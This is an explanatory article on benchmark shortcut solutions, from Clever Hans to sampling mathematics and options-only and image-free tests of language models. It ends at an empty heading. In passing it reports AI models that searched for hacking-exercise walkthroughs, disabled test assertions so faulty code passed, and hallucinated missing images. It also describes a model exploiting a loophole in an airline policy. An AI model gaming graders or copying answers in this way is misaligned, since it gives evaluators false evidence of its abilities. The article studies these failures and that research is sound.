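# Shortcut solutions: passing AI capability tests without the skill they are meant to measure

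## What a shortcut solution is

A capability benchmark is a set of questions or tasks that researchers give an AI system to find out what it can do. A shortcut solution is a correct answer that the system reaches without using the skill the question is meant to test. Most benchmarks score only the final answer, so a shortcut solution gets the same score as a correct answer reached with the skill.

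Two solvers are asked to find both roots of x² − 7x + 12 = 0. The first applies the quadratic formula and gets x = (7 ± √(49 − 48))/2, which gives 4 and 3. The second doesn't know the formula and tries whole numbers in turn. The left side is 6 for x = 1, 2 for x = 2, and 0 for x = 3 and x = 4. Both solvers answer "3 and 4" and get full marks. If the 12 is changed to 11, the formula still works and gives (7 ± √5)/2, but the second solver finds no answer because neither root is a whole number.

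The equation and the rule for scoring the answer together form a *benchmark item*. The *target skill* is the ability the item's designers want to measure, in this case solving quadratic equations in general. The *intended computation* is what a solver with that skill would do, using any method experts accept, such as completing the square or applying the quadratic formula.

Cognitive scientists use the terms *performance* and *competence* to describe the gap between the two solvers. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, use *performance* for observed behaviour, such as a test score, and *competence* for the underlying general ability that the test should reveal. How well a test measures that ability is its construct validity. A test score can overstate or understate competence. Millière and Rathkopf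 (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, give the examples of a student who cheats and passes, and a student who knows the material but fails from nerves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar failure in a language model, which could not answer a test about false beliefs in the required format even though the probabilities it assigned to the possible continuations showed the relevant ability.

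Some definitions of capability include this distinction. In Harding and Sharadin's account, which *Just aware enough* (2026) summarises, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed under suitable conditions when it "tries", and if that success is not a coincidence. Memorised answers fail the second condition, as does the number-trying solver, which succeeded only because the roots happened to be small whole numbers.

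### Clever Hans

The classic case is Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, exhibited in the early 1900s. Hans appeared to add, read, spell, name musical notes and keep track of the calendar, and he gave most of his answers by tapping a hoof. In September 1904 a commission under the psychologist Carl Stumpf looked for trickery and found none. Stumpf's assistant Oskar Pfungst then ran the experiments that settled how Hans did it, and published them in 1907.

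In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst describes changing the usual procedure by asking the horse questions to which nobody present knew the answer. Hans tapped the numeral on a card correctly in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner could see it, and in 8% of 49 tests when nobody could. For addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered one number into Hans's ear, so that only he could know both. He got 3 of 31 sums right. When the experimenters repeated each sum after learning the result, he got 29 right.

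Hans was evidently getting help from the questioner, and a test with large blinders showed that he was getting it by sight. When he could not see the questioner, he answered 2 of 35 questions correctly. When the questioner stepped into view, Hans answered 89% of 56 questions correctly with the blinders still on, so discomfort could not explain the failures. Pfungst eventually saw that people leaned forward very slightly after asking a question, which started Hans tapping, and gave a tiny upward jerk of the head at the right number, which stopped him. The questioners did not know they were doing this. Pfungst reports that anyone who knew the signs could make the horse tap any number they liked.

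In an ordinary exhibition, the correct number of taps and the jerk of the head always came together, so a horse that counted and a horse that watched would have behaved alike. Pfungst's changes separated the two, but the separation had to be thorough. In an earlier series with smaller blinders, he could not decide in 39 of 108 tests whether Hans had managed to peer round the edge, and in those tests the horse was right 72% of the time. Von Osten counted them as tests without sight, which made it seem that Hans did not need to see anyone.

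### The definition

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, give a formal definition of what they call solution hacking, and it adapts easily to shortcuts in general. Let q be an item with correct answer a\*, and let M(q) be the set of methods that experts accept as ways of using the target skill on q. Write a(s) for the final answer of a solution s. Then s is a shortcut solution if

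- a(s) = a\*, and
- at a step that q tests, s replaces the target skill with a method outside M(q).

The words "at a step that q tests" exclude steps that are incidental to the skill being tested. A solver who guesses an incidental intermediate value is therefore not taking a shortcut. For example, a solver who looks up √2 in a table during a mechanics problem still has to do the mechanics, which is what the problem tests.

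M(q) is also wider than the designer's model answer. Millière and Rathkopf imagine a language model that adds numbers by a general procedure unlike any that people use. They count it as competent at addition because its procedure works on new sums, and they deny competence to a model that has only memorised an enormous table of sums. They judge competence by how general the method is, regardless of whether it resembles human thought.

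Someone has to decide what belongs in M(q), and the decision depends on the purpose of the item, so whether a technique is a shortcut always depends on the item too. If an item tests recall of a fact, remembering the answer is the target skill. The second solver's approach to the quadratic, trying numbers, can also be the accepted method. In a lesson on factorising, pupils learn that any whole-number root of x² − 7x + 12 must divide 12, and they try the divisors in turn. The rule gives them a reason to believe they haven't missed a whole-number root.

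The clearest example is a problem solved by checking cases. Suppose a test item asks for every whole number from 1 to 15 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5. A solver who tries all fifteen finds 8 and proves that no other number works. One who starts from 1 and stops at 8 gives the same answer without checking the last seven numbers, and so does not know whether the list is complete.

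Ren and colleagues found the same contrast in chemistry. One model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% thallium by mass. It recalled thallium sulphate, confirmed that the percentage fitted, and stopped. It never calculated the percentages for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), though the problem included the percentage to distinguish between such candidates. On a similar problem, a model first turned the given masses into an equation, then tried iron, checked every stated condition and used the equation to rule out the other candidates. Both solutions tested candidates, but only the reasoning in the iron solution established the answer.

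### What it is not

Shortcuts are easiest to distinguish from wrong reasoning. A solver who applies the quadratic formula to x² − 7x + 12 = 0 but forgets that −b is +7 gets −3 and −4 instead of 3 and 4. That solver tried the intended computation and made a mistake, whereas a shortcut may contain no mistakes. Bisection, for instance, finds a root by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. Ren and colleagues point out that every step can be correct even though the problem was supposed to test analysis. A checker that looks for false steps will therefore pass the solution.

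*Contamination* means that the test's questions or answers have reached the system, in training or during the test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gives the example of models that searched the internet for walkthroughs of the hacking exercises they were supposed to solve. Read literally, the definition above covers contamination too, since copying is not an accepted method, but the two are worth distinguishing because they have different remedies. Fresh, unpublished items stop copying, but the solver who tries whole numbers could still succeed if the new equations also had small whole-number roots.

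In *grader gaming*, the system satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task. CAISI's examples include models that disabled assertions in coding tests. Assertions are checks that halt a program when a condition fails, so without them a faulty program can run to the end and pass. The shortcut solver of the quadratic is different because it has found the true roots, and even a perfect scorer of final answers would have to accept them.

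The opposite problem is that a system may lose marks for a valid method that nobody expected. In one customer-service test, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 played an airline agent whose rules forbade changes to basic economy flights. Under the scoring rubric, the correct response was to refuse. The model noticed that the rules allowed a change of cabin and that tickets in other cabins could be altered, so it upgraded the passenger and then moved the flights. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, quotes Anthropic's remark that the benchmark technically scored this as a failure. Anthropic's announcement, which the blog post *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025) also quotes, called the solution insightful and legitimate. Yet the company's longer technical document described it as exploiting a loophole, and reported that the model stopped doing it when the policy explicitly ruled out every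 route to a change. Whether the method belongs in M(q) depends on what the airline meant by its rule, which the original wording left unclear.

### Different procedures, same score

A test score cannot distinguish between two procedures that give the same answer to every item on the test, even if they would respond differently to other inputs. The score is the share of items answered correctly, so it depends only on the answers to those items. Adding items helps only if the two procedures disagree on some of the new ones.

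Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) made this point with a toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, which became the standard statement of the problem for machine learning. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. At least three rules would sort these pictures correctly, based on shape, number of white pixels or position. The network did very well on new pictures made in the same way, but those results couldn't show which rule it had learned. When the researchers moved the stars and moons to other positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to go by position.

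Moving the shapes is an *altered test*, which removes a suspected shortcut but can still be passed using the target skill. Such a test detects only the shortcut that someone suspected. If the sizes of the shapes had been randomised instead, a network that counted white pixels would have failed, but the network that went by position would still have passed.

The same thing has happened with real data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a program that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, in part from a metal token that appeared on the scans, and to combine this with how common pneumonia was there. Its accuracy was surprisingly low on scans from hospitals it had not seen before. The shortcut might have kept working on scans from the original hospitals if their rates of disease had stayed the same, but it becomes a problem when someone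 relies on the score to predict accuracy on new cases.

Why would training settle on position when shape was there to be learned? Training adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors on the examples, and either rule removes the errors. Geirhos and colleagues borrow a phrase from linguistics, the "principle of least effort", for what happens next: the network picks up whichever rule is easier for it to learn. They trace ease to four things:

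- the network's architecture,
- its training data,
- the formula that measures its errors,
- the procedure that adjusts its internal numbers.

A common formula for measuring a network's errors does little to drive further learning once a simple predictor works, and the usual training methods favour simple functions. The network's architecture matters just as much. The star-and-moon network had a separate connection for every pixel, which made position easy to use. A convolutional network could not have used that shortcut, because it applies the same small filters across the whole picture.

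The principle that networks learn the easiest solution is true by definition if "easy" just means "what the network ended up learning". It explains something only where a researcher can judge ease beforehand, for example from the architecture, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that strong claims are possible only in simple cases. Their conclusion that networks *always* learn the easiest solution goes further than that. Their article also concerns rules that a network acquires in training. Ren and colleagues observed that current language models can also take a shortcut in the middle of a solution, after a proper derivation has stalled.

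Geirhos and colleagues recommend not crediting a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut would adequately explain the result. This advice suits a test that nobody has yet checked for shortcuts. Applied to everything, it leads researchers to dismiss real abilities that a system exercises in an unfamiliar way, an error Millière and Rathkopf warn about. They observe that researchers who study language models seldom doubt a bad score as readily as a good one. Deciding a particular case requires evidence about the method the system used or about what it does when the conditions change.

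### Cheap shortcuts and expensive ones

A shortcut often saves the solver work. Suppose an item asks how many cars pass a camera in an hour of video. A solver could count the cars in two minutes of footage and multiply by thirty. If the traffic is steady and the scorer allows some margin, that is enough. This is a *sampling-based estimate*, an answer worked out from part of the input, or from random trials, when the item asks the solver to use the whole input or derive the answer exactly.

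Other shortcuts take far more computation than the intended solution. The clearest examples come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. An ARC puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of grids. Each grid has at most 30 × 30 cells in up to ten colours, and in every pair the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver has to infer the rule and produce the output grid for a new input, and one wrong cell makes the answer incorrect.

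In a simple example from *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), the rule is that background cells enclosed by a blue shape turn yellow. The first two versions of the benchmark use this format, and people need about 30 seconds to solve an average puzzle from the first. The third version consists of interactive games without instructions, according to ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

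The program that won the first ARC competition, in 2020, searched by brute force through combinations of small, hand-written grid operations. It kept any combination that turned every example input into its output, then applied that combination to the new grid. With a hundred operations, such a search has 100 million possible chains of four to consider. The winning program solved about 20% of the private test puzzles, and no single program came close to solving half. But *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that 49% of the puzzles were solved by at least one entry, mostly with variations on the same technique. It concludes that nearly half the puzzles may reward computing power rather than the efficient abstract reasoning they were meant to reward.

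A correct grid can also come from a rule the designer didn't intend. Beger and colleagues gave models such puzzles as text, with a number standing for each colour. In a puzzle about picking the middle colour, one model found the right answer by listing the colours that occurred least often and taking the one with the second-smallest number. Brute-force search may find exactly the designer's rule, but it is still a shortcut because it doesn't infer the rule efficiently from a handful of examples, which is the step ARC tests.

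## How few samples are enough to pass a test: the mathematics

A solver who counts the cars in two minutes of an hour-long video uses a thirtieth of the input. Probability theory can show how much of the input a solver needs for a given question, which ranges from far less than a thirtieth to all of it.

### Finding the more common label

Suppose a collection holds N records, each of which should be labelled A or B, and the task in a test item is to say which label is more common. The share of A is 1/2 + g, so g measures how far the collection is from a tie. The intended method is to label every record and compare the totals. A sampling solver instead labels only n records, picked at random, and answers with the label that turns up more often among them.

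The sampling solver goes wrong only if A makes up half the sample or less, which means that A's share of the sample is at least g below its share of the collection. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits the chance of this:

P(wrong answer) ≤ exp(−2ng²)

To derive it, we score each A as 1 and each B as 0. The solver errs only if D, the expected total minus its actual total, is at least ng. For any positive number t, the chance of this is at most the expected value of exp(tD) divided by exp(tng). Hoeffding showed that each draw multiplies that expected value by at most exp(t²/8), so the chance of an error is at most exp(nt²/8 − tng). This bound is smallest when t = 4g, where it equals exp(−2ng²). The same bound holds if the solver never picks a record twice.

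To keep the error below 5%, the solver needs about 1.5/g² records, where g is the majority's share minus one half. At a 60/40 split, g is 0.1 and 150 records are enough. At 51/49, g is 0.01 and the solver needs about 15,000, a hundred times as many. The bound does not depend on N, the total number of records, so a sample of 150 works as well for ten million records as for ten thousand.

### A toy benchmark

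A benchmark might have 100 such questions, each about its own collection of 10,000 records. In 90 of the collections the labels split 60/40, and in the other 10 they split 51/49. The solver reads 151 random records per question, an odd number so that the two labels cannot tie.

Hoeffding's bound is conservative. The binomial distribution gives the solver's actual chance of answering correctly, which is about 99% on the 60/40 questions and about 60% on the 51/49 questions. The solver's expected score is therefore about 95% after reading 1.5% of the data.

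The solver does little better than a coin toss on the ten close questions, but they make up only a tenth of the score. If all 100 collections split 51/49, the same solver would score about 60%. To get 95% of those right, it would have to read about 4,000 of the 10,000 records in each collection. The bound gives 15,000, which is more than the whole collection. A designer who wants to test thorough reading can keep the margins narrow, so that a solver that samples has to read many more records.

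### Questions that resist sampling

Missing a single record rarely changes the answer to a majority question, but on other questions one record can determine the answer. The table shows how the same solver would do on several questions about 10,000 records.

| Question | Result from 151 random records |
|---|---|
| Which label is more common, at 60/40? | Right about 99% of the time |
| Which label is more common, at 51/49? | Right about 60% of the time |
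| Is the number of A records odd or even? | Right half the time |
| Exactly how many records are A, if 6,000 are? | Typically wrong by several hundred |
| Which record has the highest (or lowest) value? | In the sample 1.5% of the time |
| Which record mentions a certain name, if only one does? | In the sample 1.5% of the time |

Parity is the extreme case, because a solver that has read 9,999 of 10,000 records and knows nothing about the last one still has to guess. Sampling works a little better for a maximum if an approximate answer will do, because the highest value in the sample is in the top 2% of the collection about 95% of the time. But the true maximum may be far above the rest of that 2%.

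Rare items are hard to count from a sample because a sample with no matches looks the same whether the collection contains none or a few. Agius-D'Arrigo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *SignalCount*, calculate how much such a sample can rule out. If a fraction r of the records match, the probability that n random records include no match is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 10% gives an upper limit on r of about 2.3/n. By this limit, a set of 50,000 patient records could still contain up to 115 matching patients after 1,000 records without a match.

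Counting distinct items is hard for the same reason. Suppose all 10,000 records in one log come from a single user, while a second log of the same size has 9,950 records from that user and one from each of fifty others. A random sample of 151 records from the second log misses all fifty about 47% of the time. When that happens, the sample looks the same as one from the first log, though the correct counts are 1 and 51.

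A solver can still estimate the number of distinct items with little memory if it reads every record instead of a sample. Song, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models*, use an established technique called HyperLogLog, which turns each identity into a fixed pseudo-random number and keeps a small summary of the largest results, so repeated identities don't change it. A two-kilobyte summary gave a median error of about 1.5% on streams of 200,000 records.

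### Tolerant scoring

A solver can pass a counting test by sampling unless the scorer requires the exact count. If 6,000 of the 10,000 records are A and the scorer accepts any answer within 10% of the true count, the solver that reads 151 records passes about 87% of the time.

Estimates can also work almost as well as exact counts when a question turns a count into a decision. Song and colleagues asked two models to choose, for example, between "Handle Immediately" and "Continue Monitoring", depending on whether more than 100 users had reported an error. Replacing exact counts with HyperLogLog estimates lowered accuracy from 100% to 99.2% for one model and from 93% to 89% for the other. As in the majority question, an error of a few per cent matters only when the true count is close to the threshold.

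### Which Oolong questions a sampler could pass

*OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) is a real benchmark of this kind, designed to test whether language models can analyse many small pieces of a long text and combine the results. Its synthetic half strings together short texts, such as phone messages and app reviews, each with a date and a user ID. The total length ranges from about 1,000 to 4 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The model has to work out each text's label for itself (for example, whether a message is spam) and then answer a question about the whole set.

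A language model always processes the whole text, so sampling here would mean labelling only some of the records to reach an answer.

A solver can often use a sample to answer several types of question: which label is most common, whether label A is more common than label B, and whether a label was more common before a certain date than after it. These are all majority questions or similar to them, so the sample's reliability depends on the margin. Bertsch and colleagues vary the mix of labels from one text to the next. If every share from 0 to 100% were equally likely in a two-label set, a solver that labelled 150 records would name the more common label about 97% of the time. It would fail when the right answer is "same frequency", because a sample cannot establish an exact tie.

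Questions that ask for a number are harder for a sampler. Oolong scores a numerical answer as 0.75 raised to the power of the error, so an answer off by one earns 0.75 and an answer off by five earns 0.24. The penalty for a given absolute error is the same at every text length. A text of 1,000 tokens holds about 19 app reviews, and a solver that labelled all but four of them could expect about 80% of the credit for a count. A text of 128,000 tokens holds about 2,500 reviews, and a solver that labelled only 150 could expect about 3%.

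Other questions close the opening almost completely:

- which date appears most often, when each date has only a few records,
- how many dates appear exactly a given number of times,
- in which month one label first overtook another, since an error about any earlier month can change the answer.

The other half of Oolong uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which actors play Dungeons & Dragons for hours at a time. A model can estimate the most common type of dice roll from a sample of the transcript, but it must read the whole transcript to count the rolls. It can also answer "What is the first spell cast in this episode?" by reading only the beginning, but that is a valid way to answer the question.

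Gemini 3 Pro scored highest in Bertsch and colleagues' tests. It scored 91% on the synthetic half at 8,000 tokens, 62% at 128,000 tokens, and 65% on single *Critical Role* episodes. GPT-5 scored 86%, 46% and 59% on the same three tests. Both models now have successors.

We cannot tell from these scores how often the models sampled. Comparing scores at different text lengths could help, because a model that samples should stay about as accurate on majority questions as the text grows, but do much worse on counts. The overall score does fall with length, but it combines both kinds of question, and part of the fall comes from questions the models failed to answer. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro ran out of room for its reasoning on 45% of the synthetic questions, and GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of them.

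The clearest evidence about method is against sampling. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 13% on the synthetic half, below the score for random answers. Bertsch and colleagues read samples of its reasoning and found that it labelled the records one by one until it ran out of space. In 56% of the 2,400 cases they classified, it gave no answer. This model was attempting the intended computation, and sampling would probably have raised its score. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that on such dense texts a more error-prone strategy may be better than running out of space.

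### Estimating a quantity and counting it

In perception, the solver can take in the whole input and still only estimate. People recognise up to about four objects at a glance, almost without error. For larger groups, they either count or estimate. Estimating, unlike counting, has a built-in error, and its typical size grows in proportion to the quantity (Weber's law). Someone who is usually off by 3 with 20 objects will usually be off by about 15 with 100.

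An estimate can be enough to pick the right answer when the options are far apart. *Numerosity VLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models that process both images and text on 10,800 artificial pictures of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 11, 18, 29, 46, 74 or 100 objects. In the main test, the model chose its answer from a list of options. An estimator whose guesses for a picture of 46 objects scatter by 15% around the truth would choose 46 about 87% of the time if it picked the nearest number from that list. It would say 46 only about 6% of the time if asked for the exact number without options.

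The stronger models in that test did worse than this imaginary estimator on large groups. Their accuracy was 95% for 1 to 4 objects, 86% for 5 to 20, and 52% for 20 to 100. Above 50 objects, they tended to answer too low. That pattern resembles human estimation, though a model that counts and loses its place would also tend to answer too low.

Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Give the Model a Finger*. They tested nine recent models on pictures of dots and found the largest number each could count with at least 80% accuracy. It ranged from 3 for Grok 4.20 to 150 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They then examined 30 replies in which Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote out its reasoning for pictures of 80 or more dots. In six replies, the model tallied the dots row by row and always got the exact number. In the other 24, it divided the picture into regions, estimated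 the number in each and added the estimates, which gave the exact number in eight cases.

So 8 of the 14 exact answers came from estimates. Thirty replies from one model are too few to say how common this is elsewhere, and a written explanation may leave out part of what the model computed. Still, the replies show that an exact answer to a counting question can come from a method that usually gives a wrong one.

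A model can also compare quantities that it cannot count. Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, trained a small model to count up to 99 characters in text but only up to 49 stones on a Go board. It never gave the right number for boards with 50 to 99 stones. But when asked whether a board held as many stones as a text held characters, it was right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a benchmark made of comparisons, this model would get credit for boards that it cannot count.

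### Video benchmarks with most of the video missing

Many tests of video understanding already give the model only a sample of each video's frames. *Cambrian-S* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes 32 evenly spaced frames as the standard input in the field. For an hour-long video, that is about one frame every two minutes.

To see how much of a video various benchmarks need, Yang and colleagues used Cambrian-1, a model that had learned from still images and had no video training. They gave it one of four inputs:

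- 32 evenly spaced frames,
- only the middle frame,
- written captions of the 32 frames, with no pictures,
- the question alone.

They compared the results with each other and with random guessing. When the model saw frames, it beat guessing by 10 to 30 percentage points on some benchmarks. Captions alone beat guessing by more than 20 points on six benchmarks, including EgoSchema, VideoMME and MVBench. On five, including EgoSchema and VideoMME, frames gave little or no advantage over captions. Questions that can be answered from captions mainly test language understanding, even in a video benchmark.

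However, Cambrian-1 scored below chance on VSI-Bench, which asks about the layout of rooms, and on Tomato, which depends on fine detail between closely spaced frames. Yang and colleagues' own counting task asks for the total number of objects of some kind across a long series of room tours, and gives partial credit based on relative error. Cambrian-1 scored close to zero on this task with each of the three kinds of visual information.

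Successes are more informative than failures. If a model without video training can answer a question from one frame, the question doesn't require the rest of the video. When the model fails with 32 frames, the question may need the whole video, or the model may be too weak to exploit a shortcut that exists. Leading models also failed at Yang and colleagues' companion task, which involves recalling where odd objects appeared, before a simple program called NoSense solved it.

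### Sampling as good engineering

Sampling is often the sensible way to answer a question, so it should not be treated as a sign of incompetence. Kang (2025), in *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data*, gives the example of an urban planner who wants to know how many cars pass an intersection each hour. Running a commercial image-recognition service on a year of footage from ten cameras would cost more than $10 million. Kang concludes that processing all the data is too expensive for many such uses, and most research on the problem therefore looks for approximate answers.

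Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues built SignalCount, a system that estimates how many records match a criterion that requires reading, such as "stopped metformin because blood sugar stayed high". It runs a fast classifier on at most 1,000 random records and multiplies the average estimated probability of a match by the size of the collection. This can take much less computation than the exhaustive alternative, which runs the classifier on every record and a slower language model on the promising ones.

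| Records in the collection | Cost of exhaustive scoring, relative to one estimate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1 times |
| 10,000 | 21 times |
| 100,000 | 210 times |
| More than 500,000 | 1,100 times |

At 1,000 records, the estimate also uses every record, so the factor of 2.1 comes entirely from skipping the slower model. Beyond that, the factor grows because sampling keeps the work for an estimate constant, while exhaustive scoring takes more work with each added record.

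The estimates are rough. SignalCount reports a range with each one, and in tests on new customers the range contained the exhaustive system's count 92% of the time, but the estimates' total was about 15% too high. In one set of runs, the median error was about 29% whether the system scored 500 records or 1,000, because the classifier's probabilities were wrong for particular criteria and more sampling cannot correct that. *Query-Centric Optimization of AI Workflows via Approximate Query Processing and Proxy Models* (Wang, Xu and Chan, 2026) also found that accuracy depends on the data. Errors stayed below 10% with only 10–15% of the expensive model calls when labels were evenly balanced, but substantial errors could remain with natural labels and small tables.

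Whether sampling counts as a shortcut therefore depends on what the item tests. A hospital coordinator who wants to know whether a criterion fits roughly 2,000 patients or 9,000 has asked for an estimate, so sampling is an accepted method. If an item is supposed to show that a system can check every record, sampling replaces the skill being tested. A good engineer who sampled would also report the uncertainty, or read more records if the sample was close to a tie. The solver in the toy benchmark does neither, and scoring only its final "A" or "B" cannot reveal this.

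### Two solvers with the same score

The binomial calculation shows that a sampling solver would score about 95% on average on the toy benchmark, but not that a system with that score used sampling. A solver that labels all 10,000 records every time but garbles one answer in twenty for some unrelated reason would also score 95%.

Scoring wide-margin and narrow-margin questions separately would help to distinguish the sampler from the careless reader. The sampler gets about 99% of the 60/40 questions and 60% of the 51/49 questions right, while the careless reader gets about 95% of both right. But a solver that reads every record and keeps only a rough running tally would also fail mainly on the close questions. To distinguish it from the sampler, an investigator would need to know which records affected each solver's answer.

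## Programs that lack the skill and still pass

Investigators can check whether a test requires its target skill by running a *substitute solver*, a simple program or a model denied some of the input, that lacks the skill. If a program that cannot count scores 90% on a counting test, then a score of 90% does not require counting. This check works without finding out how any particular system answered the test. The brute-force search that won the first ARC competition was a substitute solver in this sense.

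As with Yang and colleagues' tests on single video frames, a success is more informative than a failure.

The score also has to be compared with guessing, since 40% is worse than chance on a test with two options per question and far above it on a test with ten. A simple formula puts such tests on one scale:

κ = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

κ adjusts a score for chance, so random guessing gets 0 on average and a perfect solver gets 1. With ten options, a score of 40% gives κ = (0.4 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 0.33.

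### Counting words

In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) tried very simple programs on 19 benchmarks for language models. The benchmarks cover areas including legal, moral, spatial and logical reasoning, and within each benchmark, every question has the same few possible answers, such as "true" and "false".

The main program was a logistic regression, which learns a weight for how strongly each word, or pair of neighbouring words, goes with each answer. To answer a question, it adds up the weights for the question's text and picks the answer with the highest total. When it uses only single words, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" are the same input. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained it on one part of each benchmark, used a second part to choose the settings, and tested it on a third. They also tried a version that used only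 measures of readability and vocabulary.

The best version reached a κ above 0.2 on nine of the 19 benchmarks. It exceeded 0.6 on two, Corporate Lobbying and SpaceNLI, which test legal and spatial reasoning. Where guessing is right half the time, a κ of 0.6 means 80% of answers are correct. On some other benchmarks, the program did no better than guessing.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also tested whether language models used the same cues. They took results from 44 models, none newer than early versions of GPT-4, and compared their accuracy on the questions the program got right and the ones it got wrong. Models from Meta, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Writer did somewhat better on the questions the program got right, with p-values between 0.06 and 0.09 after correction for multiple comparisons. The results for Mistral AI and Writer are based on two models each. The questions with helpful words may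 also have been easier for a solver with the right skill. Pacchiardi and colleagues call this evidence inconclusive, and it is much weaker than their evidence that the benchmarks allow such shortcuts.

### Taking away the question

A program can find the right answers on a multiple-choice test without seeing the questions. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option from the list of options alone. If a benchmark had a training set, they used it. Otherwise they trained the model on half of the test and scored it on the other half.

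| Benchmark | Score from the options alone | Chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 39% | 25% | 0.19 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 34% | 10% | 0.27 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 41% | 10% | 0.34 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 51% | 10% | 0.46 |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 83% | 50% | 0.66 |
| GoldenSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 93% | 25% | 0.91 |

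On MMMU-Pro the model had neither the question nor the image, and it still got half the answers right.

The wrong options often make a shortcut possible. MMLU-Pro increased the number of options from MMLU's four to ten, using GPT-4 Turbo to write the extra wrong ones. This should have made guessing harder, but the trained model scored slightly higher than on MMLU. It may have learned to recognise options written by GPT-4 Turbo.

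Some attempts to fix these tests have also failed. In the original TruthfulQA, a solver could do well by picking the odd one out of four options. The designers responded with a version that has only one wrong option per question, but Chandak and colleagues' model scored 83% on that version. GoldenSwag is a subset of an older benchmark, HellaSwag, and its makers selected it partly because untrained models did worse on it without the question. Yet the trained model scored higher on GoldenSwag than the 87% it scored on HellaSwag.

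Chandak and colleagues recommend removing the answer options. The model writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether it matches the reference answer. They compared this method with multiple choice on mathematics problems whose free answers a program could mark reliably. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with that program, multiple-choice marking scored 0.26 and matching by a small model scored 0.97. In most of the disagreements under multiple choice, the model chose the right option but could not produce the answer without the options.

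### Taking away the picture

Researchers can also keep the question and remove the image it asks about. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) did this with picture quizzes from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) did it with six benchmarks, including MedXpertQA-MM (clinical images), MicroVQA (microscopy) and a four-option version of MMMU-Pro.

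| Questions | Model | With images | Without images | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAMA | GPT-5 | 87% | 83% | 25% |
| NEJM | GPT-5 | 81% | 68% | 20% |
| NEJM, 175 questions that need the image | GPT-5 | 66% | 38% | 20% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 66% | 44% | 20% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 62% | 44% | 20% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76% | 48% | 25% |

Unlike a program that counts words, these models can interpret images, but here they are given none. Their scores may come from medical knowledge, cues in the wording, or training on the published questions.

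Medical knowledge is a good explanation for the JAMA result. Each question describes the patient, and the clinicians who rated the benchmarks for Gu and colleagues judged most of the JAMA questions solvable from the text. Naming a disease from a good description takes real skill, but not the skill of reading scans, so the score is misleading only if someone takes it as evidence of the latter.

The 175 NEJM questions are harder to explain this way. Clinicians agreed that these questions need the image, and the text is often little more than "What is the diagnosis?" Guessing would get about 20% right, but GPT-5 got 38% without the images. Gu and colleagues then replaced the wrong options with options from other questions. GPT-5's score without images fell with each replacement, reaching 20% when all four wrong options were new. With the images, the same change made the questions easier, and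 its score rose from 66% to 91%. So the model's advantage without images came from the original set of options, either because they pointed to the answer or because the model had memorized the published question.

Without the images, GPT-4o scored 3% on the 175 questions because it often refused to answer, which Gu and colleagues suggest may be the better response. GPT-5.1 scored lower on three benchmarks when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without telling it. When they didn't mention the missing image, models often described a picture that did not exist and answered from the description. Designers who check a benchmark by asking a model to guess may therefore underestimate how much it can answer without the images.

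Asadi and colleagues report that four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without images, on average across the six benchmarks. That figure doesn't subtract the accuracy a model would get by chance. VQA-RAD, one of the six, consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that scores 70% with the images would keep 71% of its accuracy by guessing at random. The paper's separate counts for three benchmarks are lower, with models keeping between 47% and 75% of their accuracy.

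They trained a text-only version of Qwen2.5 on the public questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. The model had 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. On the private test questions, it beat every leading model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A solver can therefore outscore radiologists on this test without an X-ray. The comparison can't tell us who is better at radiology, because the model had trained on over 570,000 questions from the same source and the radiologists had not.

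### Training on the test set

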